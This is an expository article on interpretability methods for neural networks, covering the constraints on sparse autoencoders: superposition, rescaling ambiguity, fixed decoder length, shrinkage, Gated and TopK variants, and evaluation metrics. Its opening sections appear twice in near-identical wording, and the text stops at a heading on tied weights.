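# Constraints on encoder-decoder pairs in the search for interpretable feature directions

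## Encoders, decoders and why the pair needs constraints

Researchers use an encoder-decoder pair to break a neural network's internal state into parts that a person can examine one at a time. The internal state at one layer, for one input position (in a language model, one word or fragment of a word), is a vector of numbers called an activation. The encoder turns an activation into a list of feature strengths, and the decoder turns that list back into an activation. Researchers train the two together until the rebuilt activation comes close to the original. They then examine each feature, hoping that it stands for something recognisable, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. The most widely used pair is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Many different pairs rebuild the same activations equally well, so the constraints on the pair largely determine which features it learns.

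### Features as directions

A single entry of the activation, or "neuron", usually does not stand for just one property. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The alternative is to let a feature be any direction in activation space. If several features are present at once, the activation is then the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

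A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, but for many more that are nearly orthogonal. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these nearly orthogonal directions to store more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference, because when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. If features are rare, overlapping features are rarely active together, so interference does little harm.

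Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to compress 20 features of decreasing importance into 5 dimensions and then recover them. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were. When the features were sparse and the network had a ReLU at its output (a function that sets negative numbers to zero), it stored more than five, at first by placing two features in exactly opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

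### Reading a feature and writing it

When feature directions overlap, measuring a feature and reconstructing it require different vectors. Suppose two features in the plane have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with the first present at strength 2 and the second at strength 1. The activation is 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8). Reconstructing the first feature requires d₁, but the dot product of the activation with d₁ is 2.6, which is too high by 0.6 because d₂ has a component along d₁. The dot product with (1, −0.75), which is orthogonal to d₂, gives the correct strength of 2.

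Each feature has an encoder vector, whose dot product with the activation measures the feature, and a decoder vector, which is used to reconstruct the activation. In this example a perfect encoder vector exists. If a third feature is added in the same plane, there is generally no perfect encoder vector, because no nonzero vector in the plane is orthogonal to two different directions. The encoder therefore needs something besides a dot product, typically a threshold that discards small readings as leakage.

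### The sparse autoencoder

The standard SAE consists of two equations and a training loss:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Here x is the activation, with d entries, and z is the code, with m entries, usually many more than d. The matrix W_enc has m rows, one encoder vector per entry of the code. The bias b_enc is added before the ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a negative bias acts as a threshold. The columns of W_dec are the decoder vectors, together called the dictionary, and b_dec is a constant offset. A latent is one entry of the code along with its encoder vector, bias and decoder vector. The loss adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty on the total size of the code, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy is traded for sparsity.

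Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons. They fixed the length of each decoder vector at one, since otherwise the penalty could shrink without changing the reconstruction. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail.

### What a linear pair leaves open

Take away the ReLU, the biases and the sparsity penalty, and let the code have fewer entries than the activation, or as many. What remains is a linear autoencoder, x̂ = W_dec W_enc x. Choose any invertible matrix A, replace W_enc by A W_enc and W_dec by W_dec A⁻¹. The product is unchanged:

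(W_dec A⁻¹)(A W_enc) x = W_dec W_enc x

For example, let d = 2 and let both matrices be the identity, so that each latent reads and writes one coordinate. Let A have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The encoder vectors become (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the decoder vectors become (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The activation (3, 1) used to have the code (3, 1) and now has the code (4, 1), which decodes to 4·(1, 0) + 1·(−1, 1) = (3, 1), as before. The first latent now reads a different direction and the second writes a different one, but no test on the output can detect either change.

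Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) note in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that the best linear autoencoder finds the subspace in which the data vary most, but has no preferred axes within it. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point about the network under study. Multiplying a language model's word embeddings by an invertible matrix, and applying the inverse to the weights that follow, completely changes the model's coordinates but not its behavior. A single direction therefore has no meaning unless some further condition selects it.

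### Two ways of selecting directions

The classical method, principal component analysis (PCA), requires the directions to be orthogonal and ordered by variance. The first direction captures as much of the data's variance as one direction can, and each later direction captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. If no two of these variances are equal, the directions are unique up to sign.

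Penalties on the weights can give a linear autoencoder a unique set of directions. Kunin and colleagues proved that an equal penalty on the squared entries of both matrices reduces the freedom in the solution from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections, and makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, removed the rotations as well by penalising each latent at a different rate, so that the directions of highest variance go to the latents with the lowest penalty. Gradient descent finds the right subspace quickly, then turns very slowly towards the right axes. The loss hardly changes during this turn, so a good loss is weak evidence that training has reached the solution, even when that solution is unique.

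PCA is the wrong constraint for superposed features because it gives at most d directions and forces them to be orthogonal. In the earlier example, the features are d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). If every activation lies along one of these directions, and both occur equally often with the same range of strengths, PCA finds neither feature. By symmetry, it returns the line halfway between them, along (0.894, 0.447), and the line perpendicular to it.

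A sparsity penalty favours the true features, d₁ and d₂, over the PCA axes. In the PCA axes, the activation (1, 0) has coordinates of size 0.894 and 0.447, which total 1.34. In terms of d₁ and d₂, its code is 1 and 0, which total 1. Both descriptions rebuild the activation exactly, so they have the same squared error and differ only in the sparsity penalty. The penalty assumes that only a small fraction of the possible factors matter for any one observation. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) lists this assumption among the general-purpose priors for learning.

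Hillar and Sommer (2011) show in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that sparsity can determine the directions. They assume that each activation combines at most k of m directions, and that no two different codes of that sparsity produce the same activation. Given enough varied examples, every other equally sparse and exact description of the data then has the same directions, apart from their order and scale. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data. One of Hillar and Sommer's bounds on the number of examples is k + 1 random examples for every possible set of k directions, which is 135 for m = 10 and k = 2, but more than 10⁵⁴ for m = 4,096 and k = 20. That many examples are sufficient and may be far more than necessary, but the bound is too large for the theorem to offer a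 guarantee for any SAE that people actually train.

Recent work on SAEs themselves is less encouraging. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, any sparse continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. In practice, the dictionary also varies between training runs. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed, paired the decoder vectors one to one, and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. For GPT-2 Small, on a standard web dataset, 54% of the latents had a match, compared with 11% for the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. They trained on only 100 to 150 million tokens, so longer training might close some of that gap, but I think 11% is low enough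 to be a concern.

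## Encoders, decoders and why the pair needs constraints

Researchers use an encoder-decoder pair to break a neural network's internal state into parts, called features, that a person can examine one at a time. The internal state at one layer, for one input position (in a language model, one word or fragment of a word), is a vector of numbers called an activation. The encoder turns an activation into a list of feature strengths, and the decoder turns that list back into an activation. Researchers train the two together until the rebuilt activation is close to the original. They hope each feature stands for something recognisable, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. The most widely used pair of this kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Many different pairs rebuild the same activations equally well, so the constraints on the pair largely determine which features result.

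### Features as directions

A single entry of the activation, or "neuron", usually doesn't stand for one property. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The alternative is to let a feature be any direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation is then the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

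A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually orthogonal directions, but many more that are nearly orthogonal. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions along these overlapping directions. This causes interference, because when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. Interference is a small problem when features are rare, since overlapping features are then rarely active together.

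In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this effect by training tiny networks to compress 20 features of decreasing importance into 5 dimensions and then recover them. A purely linear network kept only the five most important features, however sparse the features were. With sparse features and a ReLU at the output (a function that sets negative numbers to zero), the network stored more than five, at first by placing two features in exactly opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

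### Reading a feature and writing it

When feature directions overlap, measuring a feature and reconstructing it require different vectors. Suppose two features in the plane have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with strengths 2 and 1. The activation is 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8). Reconstructing the first feature requires d₁, but the dot product of the activation with d₁ is 2.6, which is too high by 0.6 because the second feature also contributes to it. The dot product with (1, −0.75), which is orthogonal to d₂, is exactly 2.

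So each feature has an encoder vector, whose dot product with the activation measures the feature, and a decoder vector, which goes into the reconstruction. A perfect encoder vector exists in this example, but it generally would not if there were a third feature in the same plane, because no nonzero vector in the plane is orthogonal to two different directions. The encoder therefore needs more than a dot product, typically a threshold that discards small readings as leakage.

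### The sparse autoencoder

The standard SAE consists of two equations and a training loss:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Here x is the activation, with d entries, and z is the code, with m entries, usually many more than d. The matrix W_enc has m rows, one encoder vector for each entry of the code. The bias b_enc shifts each entry before the ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a negative bias acts as a threshold. The columns of W_dec are the decoder vectors, together called the dictionary, and b_dec is a constant offset. A latent is one entry of the code along with its encoder vector, bias and decoder vector. The loss adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty on the total size of the code, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity.

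Bricken and colleagues applied this recipe to a layer of 512 neurons. They fixed the decoder vectors at length one, because longer vectors would otherwise allow a smaller penalty with the same reconstruction. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and studied the one with 4,096 latents in detail.

### What a linear pair leaves open

Take away the ReLU, the biases and the sparsity penalty, and let the code have no more entries than the activation. What remains is a linear autoencoder, x̂ = W_dec W_enc x. Choose any invertible matrix A, and replace W_enc by A W_enc and W_dec by W_dec A⁻¹. The output stays the same:

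(W_dec A⁻¹)(A W_enc) x = W_dec W_enc x

For example, let d = 2 and let the encoder and decoder matrices both be the identity, so that each latent reads and writes one coordinate. Let A have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The encoder vectors become (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the decoder vectors become (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The activation (3, 1) used to have the code (3, 1) and now has the code (4, 1), which decodes to 4·(1, 0) + 1·(−1, 1) = (3, 1), as before. The first latent now reads (1, 1) instead of (1, 0), and the second writes (−1, 1) instead of (0, 1), but no test on the reconstruction can detect either change.

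Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) explain in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that the best linear autoencoder finds the subspace in which the data vary most, but has no preferred axes within it. Elhage and colleagues point out a similar freedom in the network under study. Multiplying a language model's word embeddings by an invertible matrix, and applying the inverse to the weights that follow, completely changes the model's coordinates but not its behavior. A single direction therefore has no meaning unless some further condition selects it.

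### Two ways of selecting directions

The classical condition comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which requires the directions to be orthogonal and ordered by variance. The first direction captures as much of the data's variance as one direction can, and each later direction captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. If no two of these variances are equal, the directions are unique up to sign.

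A linear autoencoder can be given a unique solution by penalising its weights. Kunin and colleagues proved that an equal penalty on the squared entries of both matrices reduces the freedom in the solution from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections, and makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, also removed the rotations by penalising each latent at a different rate, so that the directions of highest variance go to the latents with the lowest penalty. Gradient descent finds the right subspace quickly but then turns very slowly towards the right axes, and the loss hardly changes while it does. A good loss is therefore weak evidence that training has reached the unique solution, even where one exists.

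PCA is the wrong condition for superposed features because it gives at most d directions and forces them to be orthogonal. In the earlier example, the features were d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). If every activation lies along one or the other, equally often and with the same range of strengths, then by symmetry PCA returns the line halfway between them, (0.894, 0.447), and the line perpendicular to it, neither of which is a feature.

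A sparsity penalty can distinguish the true features from the PCA axes. Leaving aside the mean of the data, the activation (1, 0) has coordinates of size 0.894 and 0.447 in the PCA axes, a total of 1.34. In terms of d₁ and d₂, its code is 1 and 0, a total of 1. Both descriptions rebuild the activation exactly, so their squared error is the same, but the true features have the lower sparsity penalty. The penalty assumes that only a small fraction of the possible factors matter for any one observation, which Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, list among the general-purpose priors for learning.

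Given enough varied examples, sparsity can determine the directions uniquely, apart from their order and scale. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) shows this for activations that each combine at most k of m directions, provided that no two different codes of that sparsity produce the same activation. Every other equally sparse and exact description of the data then has the same directions, up to order and scale. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data. One of Hillar and Sommer's bounds requires k + 1 random examples for every possible set of k directions. That is 135 examples for m = 10 and k = 2, but more than 10⁵⁴ for m = 4,096 and k = 20. Far fewer examples may be enough, but no dataset comes near the number that guarantees the result at that size.

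Results for SAEs themselves are less encouraging. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, given any sparse continuous encoder that uses the whole dictionary, there is another that reconstructs equally accurately but activates different latents for some inputs. The learned dictionary can also vary with the random seed. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed and matched their decoder vectors one to one, counting a match when the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. With training text from the Pile (a large public collection), 54% of latents had a match for GPT-2 Small and 11% for the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. These training runs were short, at 100 to 150 million tokens, and longer ones might close some of the gap.

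### Why no SAE is unconstrained

Even an SAE whose encoder and decoder weights vary independently is constrained. Sparsity favours some dictionaries over others. The ReLU makes every code nonnegative, so a property with two poles needs two latents with roughly opposite decoder vectors. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs.

The encoder is also a single layer, which limits the concepts it can isolate, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions*. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. The TopK variant, which keeps the k largest readings and zeroes the rest, separates concepts by angle instead, but it allots the same number of latents to every input, however many dimensions the concept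 needs. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that each SAE design can miss concepts that another finds.

Bricken and colleagues chose the weak encoder partly because a stronger method, which searches for the best sparse code for each activation separately, might recover features that the network's own layers cannot extract.

The table sets out the main constraints and what each one settles.

| Constraint | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
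|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions in order of variance (PCA) | Every direction, if the variances differ | Signs only, but with at most d directions |
| Sparse, nonnegative code | A preference for directions that explain each activation with few latents | Scale, order, and often the choice among several good dictionaries |
| Fixed length of decoder vectors | The division of scale between code and dictionary | All angles |
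| Tied weights | Each encoder vector, given its decoder vector | The decoder vectors and the biases |
| Partial ties | How far an encoder vector may depart from its decoder vector | The choice within that limit |
| Limits on the encoder's computation | Which codes the encoder can produce | The weights within the permitted form |
| Limits on the dictionary | Where decoder vectors may lie, or how similar they may be | How the encoder reads them |
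| Invertibility | The decoder, as the inverse of the encoder | Which invertible map, and so which coordinates |

### Interpretability, faithfulness and their measures

Interpretability is how well a person or a model can describe when a latent fires and what it does. Faithfulness is how well the features match what the network itself represents and uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, illustrates the difference with sentiment. One feature may predict the sentiment of a text, another may change the sentiment of the output when a researcher amplifies it, and a third may represent the sentiment that the network assigns to the text. Each of these claims needs its own test. A latent can have a clear description and play no part in the computation, and a network may rely on a direction for which nobody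 has a short description.

Four measures recur in the literature.

L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. It measures only sparsity, but comparisons on any other metric should hold L0 equal, because a denser code makes reconstruction easier.

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the activations.

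Recovered loss measures the damage to the network's predictions when reconstructions replace its activations. The loss in question is cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives low probability to the token that actually comes next. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) gives the usual formula:

recovered loss = (CE_zero − CE_rec) / (CE_zero − CE_clean)

CE_clean is the loss of the unmodified network, CE_rec the loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and CE_zero the loss when zeros replace them. Using zeros as the baseline makes the result look better. If the three losses are 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0, the recovered loss is (11.0 − 3.4) / (11.0 − 3.0) = 95%, even though the network's loss has risen by 13%.

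Automated interpretability scores replace the human judge. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description, and a model then uses the description to predict where the latent fires in passages it has not seen. The score is the success rate of those predictions, and it depends heavily on the negative examples, because a vague description scores well if the passages without the feature are all obviously unrelated. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore ask for hard negatives, and for checks that the same description does not fit other latents equally well.

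No single metric is generally trusted. Bricken and colleagues looked for one and ended up combining manual inspection, firing frequencies, reconstruction error and toy models with known answers. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes the measures in SAEBench, a common test suite, as proxies. One of them, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier on a few latents to test whether they identify an attribute such as language or profession.

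### Why good reconstruction is not evidence of use

Cho and colleagues, among others, use explained variance and the change in cross-entropy as stand-ins for faithfulness. Both measures assess the reconstruction as a whole. In the linear case, every choice of A produces the same x̂, and therefore the same score on both measures, even when the features are entirely different. An SAE allows fewer such choices, but the measures still cannot distinguish between those that remain.

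A second difficulty is that the SAE trains on activations alone, and activations carry the structure of the text that produced them whether or not later layers use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge similar caution about earlier work in which researchers trained classifiers to extract grammatical categories or sentence length from activations. They say we need to think carefully about what we can conclude from the presence of information in a network. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in several settings, SAEs trained on networks with randomised weights reached similar aggregate scores to SAEs trained on real ones. Those scores can evidently be high even when there is no learned computation to find.

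Evidence that the network uses a feature has to come from the layers downstream. Bricken and colleagues tested one latent that seemed to represent Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. When they set the latent to zero and ran the rest of the network, its predictions of Arabic characters got worse. The SAE was not trained on these downstream effects, so they counted as independent evidence.

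Interventions of this kind can mislead. If a researcher replaces the activation with an edited reconstruction, the effect of the edit mixes with the effect of the reconstruction error. Adding only the difference avoids this by turning x into x + W_dec(z′ − z), where z′ is the edited code. Even then, the result can be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024), a direction built from two parts: one tracks the concept but has no connection to the output, while the other affects the output but is normally inactive. Copying the value along this direction from one input to another changes the answer through a route that the network did not use before the edit. The opposite error is also possible, because deleting a feature that the network does use may change nothing if the network has another route to the same result.

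## Fixing the length of the directions

The ReLU in an SAE rules out most of the ways a linear encoder and decoder can change without affecting the reconstruction, but each latent can still be rescaled. For any positive number c, ReLU(cu) = c ReLU(u). Dividing a latent's encoder vector and bias by 10 therefore divides its code entry by 10, and multiplying its decoder vector by 10 restores its original contribution to the reconstruction.

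In the earlier example, the encoder vector is (1, −0.75), with no bias, and the decoder vector is (1, 0). On the activation (2.6, 0.8), the code entry is 2 and the latent contributes (2, 0) to the reconstruction. After the rescaling, the encoder vector is (0.1, −0.075), the code entry is 0.2, the decoder vector is (10, 0), and the contribution is still (2, 0). The alignment score, the dot product of the two vectors, also stays at 1. But the sparsity penalty on this latent, λ times its code entry, falls from 2λ to 0.2λ. Repeating the rescaling brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero, while the latent remains active on exactly the same inputs.

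Without a rule about the length of the directions, training can make the penalty negligible by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions to compensate, which leaves the code as dense as before. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) shows that the same rescaling can make any smooth penalty with its minimum at zero negligible, not just the L1 penalty (a penalty on the total size of the code). It also shows that deeper decoders generally have the same problem.

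### Two remedies

Bricken and colleagues require every decoder vector to have length one. Each code entry then equals the length of its latent's contribution to the reconstruction, so the penalty can fall only if the contributions shrink. Encoder vectors can still have any length, and they need this freedom to read features at the right strength. For example, the encoder vector (1, −0.75) has length 1.25 and a cosine of 0.8 with its decoder vector, so it reads the feature at strength 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, as it should. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) calls this length the encoder's gain. The gain multiplies the latent's whole response, including the part that comes from other features.

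The second remedy comes from the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from the AI company where Bricken and colleagues worked. It lets the decoder vectors dᵢ have any length and includes that length in the penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

If dᵢ grows tenfold and zᵢ falls tenfold, their product stays the same, so the rescaling does not lower the loss. After training, Anthropic divides each decoder vector by its length, so that all have length one, and multiplies the matching encoder vector and bias by the original length. The converted SAE makes the same predictions, and its loss is the same under either formula. The two remedies therefore have the same lowest possible loss and, apart from scale, the same best dictionaries, and can differ only in how training reaches them.

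Anthropic considered the new penalty the most important change since 2023. Under the old set-up, very wide SAEs often had a higher loss, many latents that never fired, or many near-duplicates. Under the new one, Anthropic trained SAEs with millions of latents without these problems, and fewer than 1% of latents were dead. However, the update also changed the initialisation, among other things, and Anthropic had not tested every change separately, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the penalty. *Aligned Training* (2026) adopts the penalty because it works with an ordinary optimiser.

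A penalty on the squared weights can also stop the rescaling, because making a decoder vector ten times as long multiplies its penalty by a hundred. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) points out that if the decoder vectors already have length one, the sum of their squared weights is constant, and the penalty acts only on the encoder.

Fixing the length of the directions does not fix the scale of the activations. If every activation and every code entry doubles, the squared error quadruples but the L1 penalty only doubles, so the same λ has less effect. Anthropic therefore multiplies the activations in each dataset by a constant, chosen so that the average length of an activation equals the square root of its number of entries.

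### Keeping the vectors at length one

A gradient step generally changes a vector's length as well as its direction. At first, Bricken and colleagues reset every decoder vector to length one after each step. The reset interfered with the optimiser, Adam, which sizes its steps using running averages of past gradients. Those averages included the part of the gradient that points along the decoder vector. This part can only change the vector's length, and the reset cancelled that change.

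Bricken and colleagues found that removing this part before the step gave a "small but real" reduction in total loss, though they give no figure. If u is the decoder vector and g its gradient, the correction is:

g ← g − (g·u)u

For u = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (1, 0), the dot product is 0.6, so the corrected gradient is (1, 0) − 0.6·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to u. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 then gives (0.536, 0.848), whose length is 1.003. The reset is still necessary, but it changes the length only slightly. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses both the gradient correction and the reset. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, describes only the reset.

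*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) instead builds the unit-length constraint into the decoder. Training adjusts a vector v of any length, and the decoder uses v/‖v‖. Because the length of v doesn't affect the output, the gradient has no component along v.

### Scale when latents compete

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty that rescaling could lower, but scale still matters because only the k largest latents stay active. Suppose k = 1 and two latents have pre-activations of 2 and 1.5, so only the first is active. Doubling the second latent's encoder vector and bias and halving its decoder vector raises its pre-activation to 3, which makes it the active latent instead. Its contribution when active is the same as before, but the reconstruction changes because a different latent is active. The same rescaling would not change the output of a ReLU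 SAE.

If all decoder vectors have length one, the k largest readings are also the k largest contributions to the reconstruction, so it makes sense to keep those k latents. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which trains TopK SAEs on vision models, describes unit length as standard practice. A common scale matters even more in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which selects latents across a whole batch of inputs during training and afterwards applies a single threshold to all of them.

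The length of the activation also affects this competition. Without the bias, a reading equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(w, x), where w is the encoder vector, so a longer activation raises every positive reading. Most modern language models rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer reads it, so the SAE's readings depend on a length that the network largely discards. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) replaces the dot product with the cosine times a learned power of ‖x‖, and also holds the encoder vectors at length one.

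They tested this on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with explained variance equal at about 0.77. The average accuracy of single-latent classifiers over eight datasets rose from 0.667 to 0.813, though the ordinary SAE did better on sentiment. The share of latents that an automated judge found interpretable stayed near 20%. In a shorter run on a deeper layer, they removed the activation's length from the score but left the encoder lengths free. The encoder lengths drifted, and 93% of the latents died. For the longest quarter of activations, the ordinary SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals, which is hard to reconcile with its overall explained variance of 0.77.

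### Shrinkage

Even with the lengths fixed, training can still lower the L1 penalty by making active code entries too small, though this increases the reconstruction error. Suppose a latent with a unit decoder vector has to reconstruct a feature of strength 2, and λ = 1. The loss is (2 − z)² + z. The correct value, z = 2, gives a loss of 2, but the loss is lowest at z = 1.5, where it is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. In general, the loss is lowest when z is the true strength minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. At λ = 1, a feature of strength 2 therefore loses a quarter of its strength, while a feature of strength 10 loses a twentieth.

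This underestimate is called shrinkage, and it doesn't make the code sparser here, since the latent is active either way. Weighting the penalty by decoder length doesn't help, and Anthropic still listed shrinkage as an area for improvement in April 2024. A smaller λ reduces shrinkage but makes the code denser. When Anthropic lowered λ from 10 to 2 on a one-layer language model, recovered loss rose from 91% to 98%, but L0 rose from 20 to 100.

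### Gated SAEs

An ordinary encoder uses one number to determine both whether a latent is active and how strongly. Only the first of these needs a sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), compute the two separately:

gᵢ = wᵢ·(x − b_dec) + aᵢ

mᵢ = ReLU(exp(rᵢ) wᵢ·(x − b_dec) + cᵢ)

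zᵢ = mᵢ if gᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The gate gᵢ determines whether the latent is active, and mᵢ determines its strength. Both use the same encoder direction wᵢ, but each has its own bias (aᵢ and cᵢ), and rᵢ lets them differ in scale. Because they share a direction, the Gated SAE has only two more parameters per latent than an ordinary SAE, while a second full encoder would have increased the total by about half.

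For example, let aᵢ = −1, with rᵢ and cᵢ both zero. If the dot product is 2, the gate is 2 − 1 = 1, which is positive, so the latent's value is 2. If the dot product is 0.6, perhaps because of leakage from another feature, the gate is −0.4 and the latent's value is zero. An ordinary ReLU latent with a bias of −1 would also remove the leakage, but it would reduce the 2 to 1. The gated encoder is equivalent to a single layer with a JumpReLU, a function that is zero up to a threshold and equal to its input above it.

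The decoder vectors have length one, but the sparsity penalty applies to ReLU(gᵢ) and not to mᵢ. By itself, this would bring the scale ambiguity back inside the encoder, because dividing wᵢ and aᵢ by 10 and adding ln 10 to rᵢ leaves every zᵢ unchanged and cuts the penalty tenfold. A further loss term prevents this by requiring ReLU(gᵢ) to reconstruct the activation as well, through a frozen copy of the decoder.

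The extra term increases the compute for a training step by up to 50%, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with ordinary SAEs that had 50% more latents, using three language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Gated SAEs had almost no shrinkage and recovered more loss at the same L0 at nearly every site. At many sites, they recovered the same loss with half the L0.

Interpretability changed much less. Raters scored 342 latents as uninterpretable (0), possibly interpretable (1) or interpretable (2), mostly without knowing which kind of SAE each latent came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The raters were all authors or their colleagues. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude only that the two kinds are similarly interpretable, which seems right.

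Correcting the strengths explains only a small part of the improvement in reconstruction. Freezing the directions of an ordinary SAE and training only a new scale and shift for each latent removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap, so the L1 penalty had evidently made the directions worse too. When a search algorithm chose the codes instead of the encoders, the best Gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best ordinary one, which suggests that much of the benefit lies in the encoder. Giving the gate and the strength completely separate encoder weights made the results slightly worse, so sharing directions did no visible harm.

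These results are from 2024 and compare against L1 SAEs, which newer designs have also outperformed. In a later replication, Anthropic found Gated and TopK SAEs about equally good and both clearly better than L1 SAEs. TopK is simpler, and it avoids this kind of shrinkage because it puts no penalty on the code. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a TopK SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK specifically to avoid shrinkage. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, moved to a learned threshold for each latent. According to Naihin and Stambler, BatchTopK is now the default in SAEBench. Some work, such as *PHYSSAE*, still uses the L1 penalty. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that reducing shrinkage doesn't guarantee the right features, because correlated features can leave several dictionaries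 equally plausible.

### The size of an intervention

Decoder length also matters when a researcher edits a latent. Raising a code entry from 0 to 1 adds the decoder vector to the activation, which moves the activation by 1 if the vector is (1, 0) and by 10 if it has been rescaled to (10, 0). The two latents behave identically until someone edits them. Raising an entry from 0 to 1 may therefore be a very different edit in two dictionaries, and if only one of the edits changes the network's output, the reason may be the size of the edit rather than the features.

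Relative edits avoid this problem. In its April 2024 notes, Anthropic tested latents by multiplying their values by 0 or 2, which has the same effect at any scale. Patil and colleagues subtract αz_k d_k from the activation, where α sets the strength of the edit. Rescaling does not change the product z_k d_k, which is the latent's contribution, so the formula does not need decoder vectors of length one, although Patil and colleagues say it does. The constraint is necessary when the researcher chooses the value directly, for example by setting a latent to 5 on every input.

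Even with unit-length directions, steering strengths may not be comparable across dictionaries, because many SAEs train on rescaled activations. Suppose the activations have 2,500 entries and an average length of 100. Anthropic's rule would halve them, to an average length of 50, so a step of length 1 in the SAE's units is a step of length 2 in the network. Patil and colleagues divide each entry of the activation by its own standard deviation, so their conversion also depends on the direction. To compare two edits, a researcher has to convert both back to the network's units and measure their lengths there.

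## Making the encoder the transpose of the decoder

Fixing the length of the decoder vectors still lets the encoder vectors point in any direction. Tying the weights removes that freedom by making the encoder matrix the transpose of the decoder matrix, W_enc = W_decᵀ. Each latent then has only a bias and a single vector d, used both to measure the feature and to write it back. If d has length one, the alignment score is d·d = 1, so the encoder has no separate gain.

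### The case for tying

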